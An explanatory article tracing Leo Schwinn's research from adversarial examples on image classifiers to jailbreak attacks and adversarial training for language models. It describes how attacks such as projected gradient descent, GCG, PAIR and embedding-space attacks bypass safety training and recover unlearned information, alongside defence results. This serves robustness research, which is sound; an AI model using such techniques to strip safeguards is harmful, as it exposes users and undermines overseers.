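# Leo Schwinn's research career, from FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg to TU Munich

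## Early training in Erlangen and the problem of adversarial examples

Leo Schwinn is a machine learning researcher who studies robustness, which is whether a neural network still behaves as intended when someone deliberately tampers with its input. According to a personal homepage, Schwinn is a lecturer at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), which lists Schwinn in Stephan Günnemann's Data Analytics and Machine Learning group. Schwinn's research began with image classifiers at Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg (FAU) and later moved to large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

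Schwinn came to the field through medical engineering. According to FAU's profile, Schwinn studied for a bachelor's degree in medical imaging systems from October 2014 to October 2017, then for a master's in medical image and data processing until August 2019. Pattern recognition was a major in both degrees, and the master's added machine learning and deep learning. From January to March 2019, Schwinn worked as a scientific assistant in FAU's IT Security Infrastructures Lab. The earliest paper on the profile, from March 2019, was a contribution to the German acoustics conference DAGA on how pathologies affect automatic age estimation.

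In September 2019 Schwinn became a doctoral candidate in Björn Eskofier's Machine Learning and Data Analytics Lab at FAU. In his CV, he describes his doctoral topic as uncertainty and robustness in neural networks, with a focus on adversarial examples and on covariate shifts, where the data a model receives in use differ from its training data.

On 11 November 2020, Schwinn and René Raab, also from Eskofier's group, gave the talk preserved in FAU's *Introduction to Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning*. Raab's microphone was failing, so Schwinn began with deep learning's successes, such as self-driving cars, tumour detection and a program that beat a top human Go player. He corrected the claim of "superhuman" image recognition, which meant only that a network had beaten the one person who had worked through the whole data set by hand. Raab then turned to the limitations. In one example,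 a network recognised a panda with roughly 60% confidence, but after someone added a little noise to the picture, it classified the animal as a gibbon with very high confidence, though a human would still see a panda. As a physical example, Raab described a self-driving car approaching a stop sign with a few white and red stickers on it.

### Small changes and wrong answers

Raab traced the problem to two papers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a hardly perceptible change can make a network misclassify an image. They found the change by maximizing the network's prediction error. The same change could fool a second network trained on different images, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. The panda example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014)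 changed each pixel by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, require that the altered image be close to the original and that the model give it a label other than the true one. Researchers use a threat model to specify what the attacker knows, wants to achieve and may change, including by how much. A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the defence. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Most work on images assumes a white-box attacker. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*,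 justify this assumption with Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change to an input that the threat model allows. Without one, an attack would be meaningless, since the attacker could swap the panda for a photograph of a gibbon. A common measure for images is the ℓ∞ norm, the size of the change to whichever pixel changed most. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets every pixel change by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), which Schwinn co-wrote, credits fixed budgets like this one with making attacks and defences on images comparable.

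Why such small changes suffice is easiest to see in a linear classifier. This was Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, and they offered it against earlier guesses that blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and decides by the sign of the total. Suppose an image scores +0.2, which means "panda", and the absolute values of the weights add up to 10. The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. Each of these changes lowers the score by ε times the size of that pixel's weight, so the whole shift is

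ε × (sum of the absolute weights) = 8/255 × 10 ≈ 0.314

The score drops from +0.2 to about −0.114 and the decision flips, though six steps out of 255 would have been enough to flip it. This arithmetic ignores pixels that are already fully black or white and cannot move further.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the score. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.001, and each pixel is randomly moved up or down by 8/255. The effects mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.003, a hundredth of what an attacker achieves by making every pixel push the score in the same direction. With more pixels of similar weight, the attacker's total effect grows in proportion, while the change to each pixel stays the same.

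Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that they are linear enough for the same trick to work. The attacker uses the gradient instead of the weights. For each pixel, the gradient gives how fast the network's loss (its measure of error) rises as that pixel brightens. The attack takes a single step, moving every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it made one type of deep network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. This used a large ε of 0.25, which Goodfellow and colleagues defended by arguing that the digits are essentially ink or no ink and that people can still read them.

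### Training on the worst case

The obvious remedy is to show the network such images while it learns. Adversarial training means training a model on worst-case inputs generated during training, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that later work uses:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

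Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change, L for the loss and E for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that keep the average loss low even under that worst change. In practice, the computer first attacks each batch of images, then updates the weights on the altered images as if they were ordinary training data.

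Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a simpler version with their one-step attack, and the error on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained networks on images with random noise of the same size. Those networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of the altered digits, roughly as one would expect from the linear example.

Mądry and colleagues used a stronger attack, projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and pulls the image back inside the budget after each one. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept only 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. They also found that robust networks need to be considerably larger than ordinary ones.

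In theory, if the loss in this formula stays small even at the inner maximum, no change within the budget can fool the network. But nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, and projected gradient descent only searches for it. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around individual images and kept finding similar loss values, so they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. They could not rule out rare points with higher loss that the search had missed. Any robustness figure obtained this way depends on how good the attack was, and much of the field learned this from its own mistakes over the following years.

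### How published defences failed

Athalye and colleagues pointed out that a single successful attack breaks a defence, while its inventor has to show that no attack within the threat model can succeed. The failure of a standard attack therefore proves little. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence, is a stronger test.

In 2018, the most common problem was the gradient. An attacker who follows a useless gradient fails to find adversarial examples, so the network looks robust even though they still exist. Athalye and colleagues called this effect obfuscated gradients and found three causes. Some defences contain steps that have no usable gradient. Others add randomness, so the gradient from a single run points in a misleading direction. In a third group, the computation is so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes during backpropagation.

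Thermometer encoding is a clear case of the first kind. It replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips a digit, so the encoding changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the network forwards as usual but replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient backwards. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong at each step of the attack but good enough over many steps. Against randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

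| Defence | Images | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under the attacks of Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet (large photographs) | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which "cleans" an image before classifying it | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

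They had examined nine papers from the 2018 edition of ICLR, a major machine learning conference, whose claims of robustness to white-box attackers came without mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks defeated six of these completely, within the threat models their inventors had set, and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially, succeeding on 45% of the images. The two papers whose defences withstood the attacks both used forms of adversarial training, and the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training, as in the second row of the table, made the network less robust than adversarial training alone, probably because the encoding had weakened the attack used in training.

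Athalye and colleagues also listed signs of the problem that researchers could look for in their own results. A one-step attack should not outperform a many-step attack, and an attacker without access to the model's weights should not outperform one with access. An attack allowed to change the input without limit should always succeed. If any of these conditions fails, the attack is probably at fault, and the robustness figure means little.

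The advice spread quickly. Hardly any defence papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether the newer defences were more robust as a result. They picked thirteen defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, to cover different ideas, and reported results for all of them. None of the thirteen held its claimed accuracy, and most were no more robust than an undefended network. The inventors of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

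This second round is more troubling, because almost all of these papers included the kind of evaluation the field now expected. Many reused an adaptive attack built for an earlier defence without considering what the new one required. Some used an objective that was a poor proxy for a successful attack, so even a perfect search would have failed. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. They called the fault "methodological rather than technical" and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own. They accepted that the ideas behind the thirteen defences might still have some merit, but said the evidence for them did not show it.

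Schwinn began doctoral work on image classifiers in the middle of this history and keeps returning to it in later work on language models. Schwinn and colleagues blame the lost decade largely on researchers pursuing better benchmark numbers with too little care for evaluation, and they warn that research on language models is starting to repeat the mistake.

### The vocabulary for language models

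A language model splits text into words or pieces of words and represents each piece as a list of numbers, called its embedding. An attacker can't shift a word by 8/255 as they could a pixel value, so gradient methods developed for images work poorly on text itself. They can change the embeddings directly, by any amount, but only with access to the model's weights.

Safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give an answer its safety training should prevent. Beyer and colleagues point out that jailbreak research has no agreed counterpart to ε, because the field has not settled how to measure the difficulty of breaking a language model. Researchers mostly run a set of known attacks and compare attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts judged to have produced a harmful answer.

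An image classifier's errors are easy to count because each label is either right or wrong. Deciding whether a paragraph is harmful takes judgement, and having people read thousands of answers is expensive, so researchers usually use an LLM judge, a second language model that classifies the first model's answers.

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer reveals certain information. RC Trust's *When language models remember too much* (2026), a report on a talk by the computer scientist Ivan Habernal, lists the usual reasons for unlearning: copyrighted books, personal information, and data that someone has asked a company to delete.

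## Doctoral research on image classifiers, 2019 to 2022

Schwinn's doctoral thesis is *Detektion, Quantifikation und Mitigation von Robustheitsanfälligkeiten in Tiefen Neuronalen Netzen* ("Detection, Quantification, and Mitigation of Robustness Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks"). Schwinn's candidacy ended in November 2022, according to FAU's page *Dr. Leo Schwinn*, and the German National Library gives 2023 as the thesis's year of publication. The library's record lists two contributors: Björn Eskofier, who supervised the doctorate, and Gauthier Gidel, at whose lab in Montreal Schwinn gave a talk in 2023. On the homepage *Leo Schwinn*, Schwinn mentions winning the ATE dissertation prize. The prize goes to doctoral students at FAU's Faculty of Engineering for outstanding scientific achievements, according to *ATE doctorate prize for Erik Sippel*, an FAU notice about another winner.

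Three robustness papers from these years match the three nouns in the title. Eskofier, René Raab, An Nguyen and Dario Zanca, all at FAU, co-wrote all three, and the mathematician Leon Bungert worked on two. According to Bungert's *Curriculum Vitae*, Bungert received a doctorate in Erlangen in 2020 and became a professor in Würzburg in 2023. Schwinn's side projects included a deep learning system that predicts the length of a ski jump shortly after take-off.

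### Detecting untrustworthy predictions

In *Identifying Untrustworthy Predictions in Neural Networks by Geometric Gradient Analysis*, Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) built a detector that runs alongside an unmodified classifier and flags images that a person could then check. The detector is meant to catch adversarial examples and out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs unlike the training set, such as a house number shown to a network trained only on images of animals and vehicles.

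The method starts from the gradient that attackers use. An attacker computes it with the true label as the right answer. Schwinn and colleagues compute it once for every class, each time treating that class as the right answer, and keep only the signs:

s_i(x) = sign(∇ₓ L(F(x), i))

F is the network, x is the image, L is the loss and i is the class. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values and ten possible classes, so the result is ten maps, one per class, each a list of 3,072 +1s and −1s.

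The next step compares every pair of maps by cosine similarity:

c_ij = (s_i · s_j) / (|s_i| |s_j|)

The cosine similarity of two maps made of plus and minus ones is the share of positions where they agree minus the share where they disagree. Maps that agree on 80% of positions score 0.6, and maps that agree on half score 0. The scores form a ten-by-ten cosine similarity matrix.

When the network is right, the predicted class's map generally points the opposite way from the other nine, which point in largely the same direction. On an adversarial example or an outlier, those nine point in different directions. To explain this, Schwinn and colleagues proposed that a correctly classified image usually sits in a local minimum of the loss for its class, while a misclassified one does not. They checked this on handwritten digits by adding random noise to each digit 1,000 times and examining the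 gradients nearby. The gradients around correctly classified digits were consistent with fairly wide minima, while those around misclassified digits looked more like gradients near a saddle point.

In the last step, the method splits the matrix's 45 distinct pairs into nine that involve the predicted class and 36 that do not. For each group it computes the mean, maximum, minimum, standard deviation and a quantity called energy, which gives ten numbers per image. To flag unusual images, a simple outlier detector learns the normal pattern of these numbers from correctly classified training images alone, so it needs no adversarial examples for training.

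Schwinn and colleagues chose a threshold at which one in twenty ordinary, correctly classified images set off a false alarm. The detector then caught 92.6% of successful projected gradient descent attacks on CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those typical of each class, caught 85.9%, although it had trained on adversarial examples. A check that flagged low-confidence predictions caught none, because projected gradient descent produces confident mistakes, but it did best on attacks that stop at the boundary between two classes, where confidence is low. The Mahalanobis method did better on house numbers and other outliers, at 88.2% against the detector's 84.2%. The detector also worked on electrocardiograms of fetuses, where it caught 96.7% of the gradient attacks.

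Calculating one gradient per class takes a lot of compute when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100, using only the five most likely classes barely changed the results.

An attacker who knows about the detector has to both fool the network and keep the matrix looking normal. Schwinn and colleagues built an attack that pursued both goals, and the detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 69.7%. But this attack fooled the classifier on only 1,354 of 10,000 images, whereas ordinary gradient attacks fooled it on all 10,000. It was therefore weaker than two ordinary attacks by the count that matters to a user, the number of images that both fool the classifier and escape detection. Multiplying the number of images that fooled the classifier by the share that went undetected gives about 410 for this attack, about 740 for plain projected gradient descent, and about 970 for a version of projected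 gradient descent aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class.

Schwinn and colleagues took this as a sign that the two goals conflict, because the attack caused fewer misclassifications as they gave more weight to the matrix. The attack may instead have been ineffective. It relied on gradients of gradients, and they acknowledged that it might suffer from obfuscated gradients, the fault that had caused earlier defences to fail. To check, they plotted the matrix's average value around a sample digit and found a smooth surface that an attack should be able to follow. One such plot isn't much evidence, and they invited other researchers to break the method.

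### Measuring robustness with stronger attacks

The group also worked on the attacks that researchers use to measure robustness. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) studied 19 published CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attack, and found two reasons why standard attacks made some of them seem more robust than they were. The first is the scale of the network's raw outputs, called logits. If one logit is far larger than the rest, the computer rounds the usual loss, cross-entropy, to exactly zero, and the attack has no gradient to follow. If all the logits are close to zero, the loss hardly changes from step to step. The second is that the attacks kept pushing images towards the same few wrong classes, such as cats towards dogs and planes towards ships, and missed other ways to fool the network.

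Their replacement loss, Jitter, rescales the logits to a fixed range and measures the distance between the network's output and the correct answer. It also adds random noise to the output so that the attack tries more directions. On all 19 networks, the same attack lowered accuracy more with Jitter than with any of three established losses. For 15 of them, the improvement over the next best loss was less than one percentage point. The improvement was much larger on one network, which kept 52.33% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack and 21.33% against the best of the established losses, but only 7.54% against Jitter. With more steps and restarts, that fell to 1.03%. Rescaling alone accounted for most of the drop, which means that much of this network's apparent robustness had come from the size of its outputs.

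Jitter's perturbations were also much smaller, with an average length of 0.19, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the other losses. This comparison is less informative because Jitter keeps shrinking a perturbation after the attack succeeds, while the others don't. The paper appeared in *Applied Intelligence* in 2023.

### Choosing the most robust answer

In July 2022, Schwinn, Bungert and colleagues presented a test-time defence at ICML in the paper *Improving Robustness against Real-World and Worst-Case Distribution Shifts through Decision Region Quantification*. They wanted a single method that would help a trained network handle both everyday changes, such as blur or rotation, and deliberate attacks. Schwinn conceived the method and ran all the experiments, partly during an internship at the Mila institute in Montreal.

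Decision Region Quantification (DRQ) assumes that if an attacker has moved a picture of a cat into a region the network classifies as "dog", that region is probably small and fragile, and a more robust "cat" region lies nearby. DRQ therefore runs its own attacks around the image to find which classification is hardest to change.

The calibration step decides how far to look. It searches for the nearest image that the network confidently assigns to a different class and takes the distance as the search radius:

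ε_p = min { ‖x − x̃‖ : F(x̃) ≠ F(x), f(x̃) ≥ c }

In this formula, F(x) is the class the network predicts, f is its confidence in that prediction, and c is the confidence required. For networks that had already been adversarially trained, Schwinn and colleagues skipped this step and used twice the training budget, or 16/255 for CIFAR-10 networks trained at 8/255.

For each class i, the exploration step then searches within that radius for the image x̃_i that the network most confidently assigns to that class. This is an ordinary targeted attack, except that the defender runs it. The search must also cover the originally predicted class, because otherwise an attacker could bias the comparison by choosing how close the image lies to a boundary.

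In quantification, DRQ attacks each of these candidates in turn. Within a smaller radius, αε_p, it looks for the point where the network's confidence in class i is lowest. The answer is the class whose lowest confidence is highest:

F_DRQ(x) = argmax over i of [ min over x̂ in B(x̃_i; αε_p) of f_i(x̂) ]

B(x̃_i; αε_p) is the set of images within αε_p of the candidate, and f_i is the confidence in class i. Suppose the network classifies an altered image of a cat as "dog". Exploration finds a nearby image that the network classifies as "dog" with 90% confidence and another that it classifies as "cat" with 85%. Under attack, the confidence in "dog" drops to 30% and the confidence in "cat" to 55%, so DRQ predicts "cat".

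The group set α to 0.5. At α = 0 there is no second attack, and every class keeps its best score. At α = 1 the second attack can reach all the way back to the original image, so no class can end up with more confidence than it started with. Bungert and Schwinn also worked out a guarantee for the case of two classes. Let u be the network's score for class 1, so that a low score means class 0, and suppose the image sits at the bottom of a bowl-shaped dip in u that extends at least twice the search radius ε. At α = 0.5,

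u_DRQ(x) ≥ u(x) + (μ/4) ε²

where μ measures how steeply the dip curves. DRQ thus pushes the score up and out of the dip, as it should if the dip is a false one. The push may be too small to change the label, though, and the formula applies equally to a dip that is there for good reason. Whether DRQ corrects more mistakes than it causes is a question for experiments.

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of four existing networks on CIFAR-10 before and after adding DRQ with distances measured in the ℓ∞ norm. The corruptions include noise, blur and artificial weather, all at their strongest setting, and the rotations go up to 20 degrees in either direction.

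| Network | Unaltered images | Corruptions | Rotations | Worst case over several attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ adversarial training, first network | 83.34 → 82.44 | 66.41 → 68.44 | 43.74 → 61.31 | 43.37 → 48.52 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training, second network | 89.48 → 89.22 | 72.58 → 73.12 | 51.93 → 64.56 | 61.51 → 64.41 |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 88.67 → 88.63 | 71.96 → 70.08 | 43.49 → 60.03 | 66.77 → 75.16 |
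| No adversarial training | 95.08 → 95.07 | 81.33 → 81.61 | 74.93 → 74.00 | 0 → 0 |

The gains on rotated images were the most striking, and they don't depend on the quality of an attack because no attacker is involved. Gains on corrupted images were small. Against attacks, DRQ helped only networks that already had some robustness. The preprint's text gives "up to 5.15%" as the largest gain against attacks, but its table shows 8.39 points for the network with ℓ2 training. For the network without adversarial training, measuring distance in the ℓ2 norm instead raised accuracy on rotated images to 87.66%, but accuracy under attack stayed at zero.

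These searches make DRQ slow. Accuracy levelled off at about 20 steps per search, which comes to roughly 400 gradient steps per prediction with ten classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Schwinn and colleagues searched only the ten most likely. An attacker could exploit this shortcut by pushing the true class out of the top ten, so they did not test DRQ under attack on ImageNet.

### Whether the gains against attacks are real

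Schwinn and colleagues knew how such defences had failed before and designed two adaptive attacks. Both search for adversarial examples that stay misclassified when disturbed, since these should be the hardest for DRQ to correct. One attack disturbs them with random noise and the other with small attacks. On the first network in the table, no single standard attack reduced accuracy with DRQ below 58.97%, but the noise-based attack reduced it to 52.62%. All the attacks together reduced it to the reported 48.52%. A network using DRQ without adversarial training kept 84.49% accuracy against one standard attack but 0% against the adaptive ones.

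They also ran the checks for obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues had recommended. Accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew to 32/255, as it should, and quadrupling the number of attack steps lowered accuracy by only 0.59 points. An end-to-end attack on DRQ was only marginally more effective than the adaptive attacks with the same number of steps, but its gradients vanished or exploded, so this result is weak evidence of DRQ's robustness.

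That gap matters because of what happened to similar methods. At the same ICML, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, retested nine recent defences that, like DRQ, run an optimisation or another iterative procedure for each prediction. DRQ was not among them. All nine had overstated their robustness. Five of them, like DRQ in its successful cases, sat on top of a network that was already robust:

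| Defence | Accuracy under attack as first reported | Retest by Croce and colleagues | Same network without the defence | Computing time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF, which adds a layer designed for stability | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Hedge Defense, which pushes the image away from all classes at once | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversaries, which raise confidence in the first prediction | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
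| AID-purifier, which makes the image look less attacked to a second network | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Reversal with natural supervision, which restores structure typical of natural images | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |

Four of the five made the network less robust, and the fifth made no difference. The gains that disappeared were about as large as most of DRQ's.

Croce and colleagues also recommend a way to attack defences whose many iterations make the gradient useless, which was the problem with the end-to-end attack on DRQ. The attacker replaces the gradient with an approximation, for instance by averaging gradients over the intermediate images that the defence produces. An attack of this kind reduced one defence's accuracy from a reported 51.02% to 3.7%. Schwinn and colleagues describe no such attack on DRQ. Their adaptive tests are better than those used for many of the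 nine defences, several of which had been tested mainly on adversarial examples made for the unprotected network. But the most informative test is missing, and the gain of about five points on the first network could well shrink or vanish under it, though the results on rotations would not change.

In the paper, Schwinn and colleagues ask other researchers to design attacks that get around DRQ, and their slides for the conference talk include the question "Can it stand the test of time?" No independent retest of DRQ or of geometric gradient analysis has been found.

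Other test-time defences have had mixed results since. DiffPure uses an image-generating diffusion model to clean each picture before classification, and its developers reported 71.29% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. A later evaluation found 51.13%, and *ADBM* (2024) reported 45.83% after computing the full gradient and averaging over many random draws. In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng (2024) switch off the neurons that matter least to the predicted class. They claim an average improvement of only 1.5% over earlier test-time defences under adaptive attacks. The cleaning method in *PurSAMERE* (2026) avoids randomness and kept 67.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ attack, but that figure, like DiffPure's 71.29%, comes from the developers' own attacks.

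## The move to Munich and the turn to language models

Schwinn was a visiting researcher at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, from January 2022 to January 2023, according to FAU, while finishing his doctorate in Erlangen. Doina Precup supervised the stay, and Schwinn's CV also lists Yoshua Bengio as co-supervisor. The German Academic Exchange Service funded the project, part of which took place online because of the pandemic.

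Precup co-wrote the paper on Decision Region Quantification and two papers on how people look at pictures. According to the abstract on Schwinn's Mila profile, their Neural Visual Attention algorithm gives a network a sharp view only around one point at a time, like that of the human eye. The task of classifying or reconstructing the picture guides where the network looks next. Its paths across a picture resembled human ones more closely than those of earlier models that were also not trained on recorded eye movements.

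From January to November 2023, Schwinn was a postdoc in Eskofier's lab at FAU, working on robust learning from limited data. He also worked on machine learning for autonomous driving at Robert Bosch. He started this job in 2022 according to his CV, and after his doctorate according to his homepage. These can both be right if he started soon after his doctoral candidacy ended in November 2022.

In November 2023 he joined Günnemann's group at TUM as a postdoc, and by June 2024 he had filled a doctoral position in his own research group within Günnemann's chair. The speaker biography in *Adversarial Threats and defenses in LLMs*, Munich NLP's announcement of an April 2025 talk, lists him as a lecturer and as an independent visiting researcher at Mila with Gauthier Gidel, so his connection to Montreal continued after the 2022 stay.

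The Technical University of Munich lists four research areas for Günnemann: graphs and networks, reliable machine learning, scientific applications such as molecules, and sequential data, including text and time series. Adversarial attacks were an established subject there. Günnemann's work on attacks against neural networks for graphs had won the best research paper award at KDD, a data mining conference, in 2018.

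Gidel and David Dobre, a researcher in Montreal, were already working with Schwinn before he moved to Munich. In a May 2023 preprint, they and colleagues at FAU studied certified defences, which come with a proof that no change within the perturbation budget can alter the network's answer. They added images from a diffusion model to the training data. According to the abstract on Schwinn's Mila page, this raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.95 percentage points for one threat model and 1.39 for another.

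### A warning about evaluation

The turn to language models began in October 2023 with a short workshop paper, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*. In it, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) argued that faulty evaluations had held back research on image classifiers, because overstated results made it harder to tell which ideas worked and took time to correct.

Schwinn and colleagues expected the same to happen with language models, with worse consequences because millions of people were already using them. An efficient automated attack on chatbots had appeared in July 2023, and the first defences followed within weeks. They tested one that came with a mathematical guarantee, which depended on a narrow assumption about what the attacker would do. In less than a day, they showed that the guarantee failed without that assumption. The defence's code was not yet public,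 so they did not call this a full evaluation.

To prevent such mistakes, they listed what a threat model for language models should specify:

- whether the model has a system prompt (standing instructions from its operator), and whether the defender may tailor it
- which part of the input the attacker controls
- whether the attacker can use images or audio as well as text
- whether the goal is one exact answer, an answer to a particular harmful request, or any harmful output
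- how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the attacker may change
- whether the attacker changes text or embeddings

They advised keeping these limits as loose as is realistic, because a defence tested only against a tightly restricted attacker will probably fail against a less restricted one. But for benchmarks they preferred small, simple sets of harmful requests. Results on a shared test are easy to compare, although people disagree about what counts as harmful. Researchers may tune their defences to a narrow test, but a drop in robustness on a newer test would reveal the tuning.

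The same paper contained the new finding that attackers with access to a model's weights can get harmful answers far more efficiently by changing embeddings than by changing words. At NeurIPS the following year, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) reported in *Soft Prompt Threats* that embedding-space attacks bypass safety training more efficiently than word-level attacks or further training do, and can also recover information that unlearning was supposed to remove.

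### Training against changes to embeddings

Embedding-space attacks are dangerous because they take little compute, which also makes them useful for adversarial training, where every batch of data needs a fresh attack. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) built a defence on this idea in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. Sophie Xhonneux, a researcher at Mila who had also worked on *Soft Prompt Threats*, was first author, and Gidel and Schwinn were among the co-authors.

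Searching over words is slow because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. R2D2, an earlier method for adversarial training of language models, searched this way. It needed 2,570 forward and backward passes through the model to compute one adversarial example, while an embedding-space attack needed 20. Xhonneux and colleagues asked whether a model trained only against changes to embeddings would also resist attacks written in ordinary text.

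Each training example consists of a harmful request x, a safe answer y and a harmful answer ŷ. The safe answer is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The budget ε here limits how far the change δ may move each token's embedding. The attack steers the model towards the particular answer ŷ, whereas the usual attack on images only steers away from the correct label.

Their first method, C-AdvUL, combines two losses. One trains the model to resist the attack:

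L_robust = −E [ log f(y | x + δ) − log f(ŷ | x + δ) ]

f(y | x + δ) is the probability that the model gives answer y to the altered request, and E is the average over the harmful requests. Lowering this loss makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. If the model under attack gives the refusal a probability of 0.2 and the harmful answer 0.4, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training changes these to 0.6 and 0.05, it falls to about −2.48.

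A model could do well on this loss by refusing everything, so the other loss trains it to keep giving good answers to ordinary requests:

L_utility = −E [ log f(y | x) ]

Here x and y come from a collection of normal conversations, with no attack applied. The training data contained seven such conversations for every harmful request. Even so, the term that pushes down the harmful answer tended to dominate, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. When training pushed this too far, models stopped answering harmless requests, so Xhonneux and colleagues set cut-offs beyond which further improvement has almost no effect on training.

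C-AdvIPO, their other method, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original, f₀:

h = log [ f(y | x + δ) / f(ŷ | x + δ) ] − log [ f₀(y | x) / f₀(ŷ | x) ]

L = E [ (h − 1/(2β))² ]

h measures how much more the trained model favours the refusal under attack than the original model did without one. Training pulls h towards a fixed target, 1/(2β). With β = 0.25, the target is 2, so the refusal's advantage over the harmful answer should be e², or about 7.4, times its original value. Overshooting the target raises the loss, so training doesn't keep pushing the model further towards refusal. The copy of the original model receives only the unaltered request, because attacking its input as well made training unstable. A later version of the paper calls the two methods CAT and CAPO.

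Xhonneux and colleagues applied C-AdvUL to five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and C-AdvIPO to the two smallest. They tested the models with 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. GCG is an automated attack that adds optimised text to a request, while AutoDAN and PAIR produce more natural-looking jailbreaks. The table gives attack success rates in percent before and after training, followed by two measures of usefulness, the MT-Bench grade for conversations (out of 10) and the percentage of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

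| Model and method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (2B), C-AdvUL | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 5.76 → 4.64 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemma (2B), C-AdvIPO | 70 → 17.5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 12.5 | 5.76 → 4.58 | 100 → 100 |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B), C-AdvUL | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 | 8.14 → 7.39 | 97.5 → 65 |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B), C-AdvIPO | 25 → 0 | 12.5 → 0 | 40 → 0 | 8.14 → 7.53 | 97.5 → 90 |
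| Mistral (7B), C-AdvUL | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 | 6.74 → 5.81 | 100 → 100 |
| Zephyr (7B), C-AdvUL | 75 → 5 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 10 | 7.28 → 5.51 | 100 → 99 |
| Llama 2 (7B), C-AdvUL | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 6.27 → 6.04 | 97.5 → 95 |

Robustness to changed embeddings carried over to text attacks, though unevenly. GCG and AutoDAN became much less effective on every model, but PAIR still succeeded on most requests to Mistral and was as effective as before against Phi-3-Mini with C-AdvUL. Xhonneux and colleagues report "100%" robustness for Phi-3-Mini with C-AdvIPO, but this covers only the three attacks in the table. Another attack, which fills the prompt with examples of compliant answers, succeeded 17.5% of the time.

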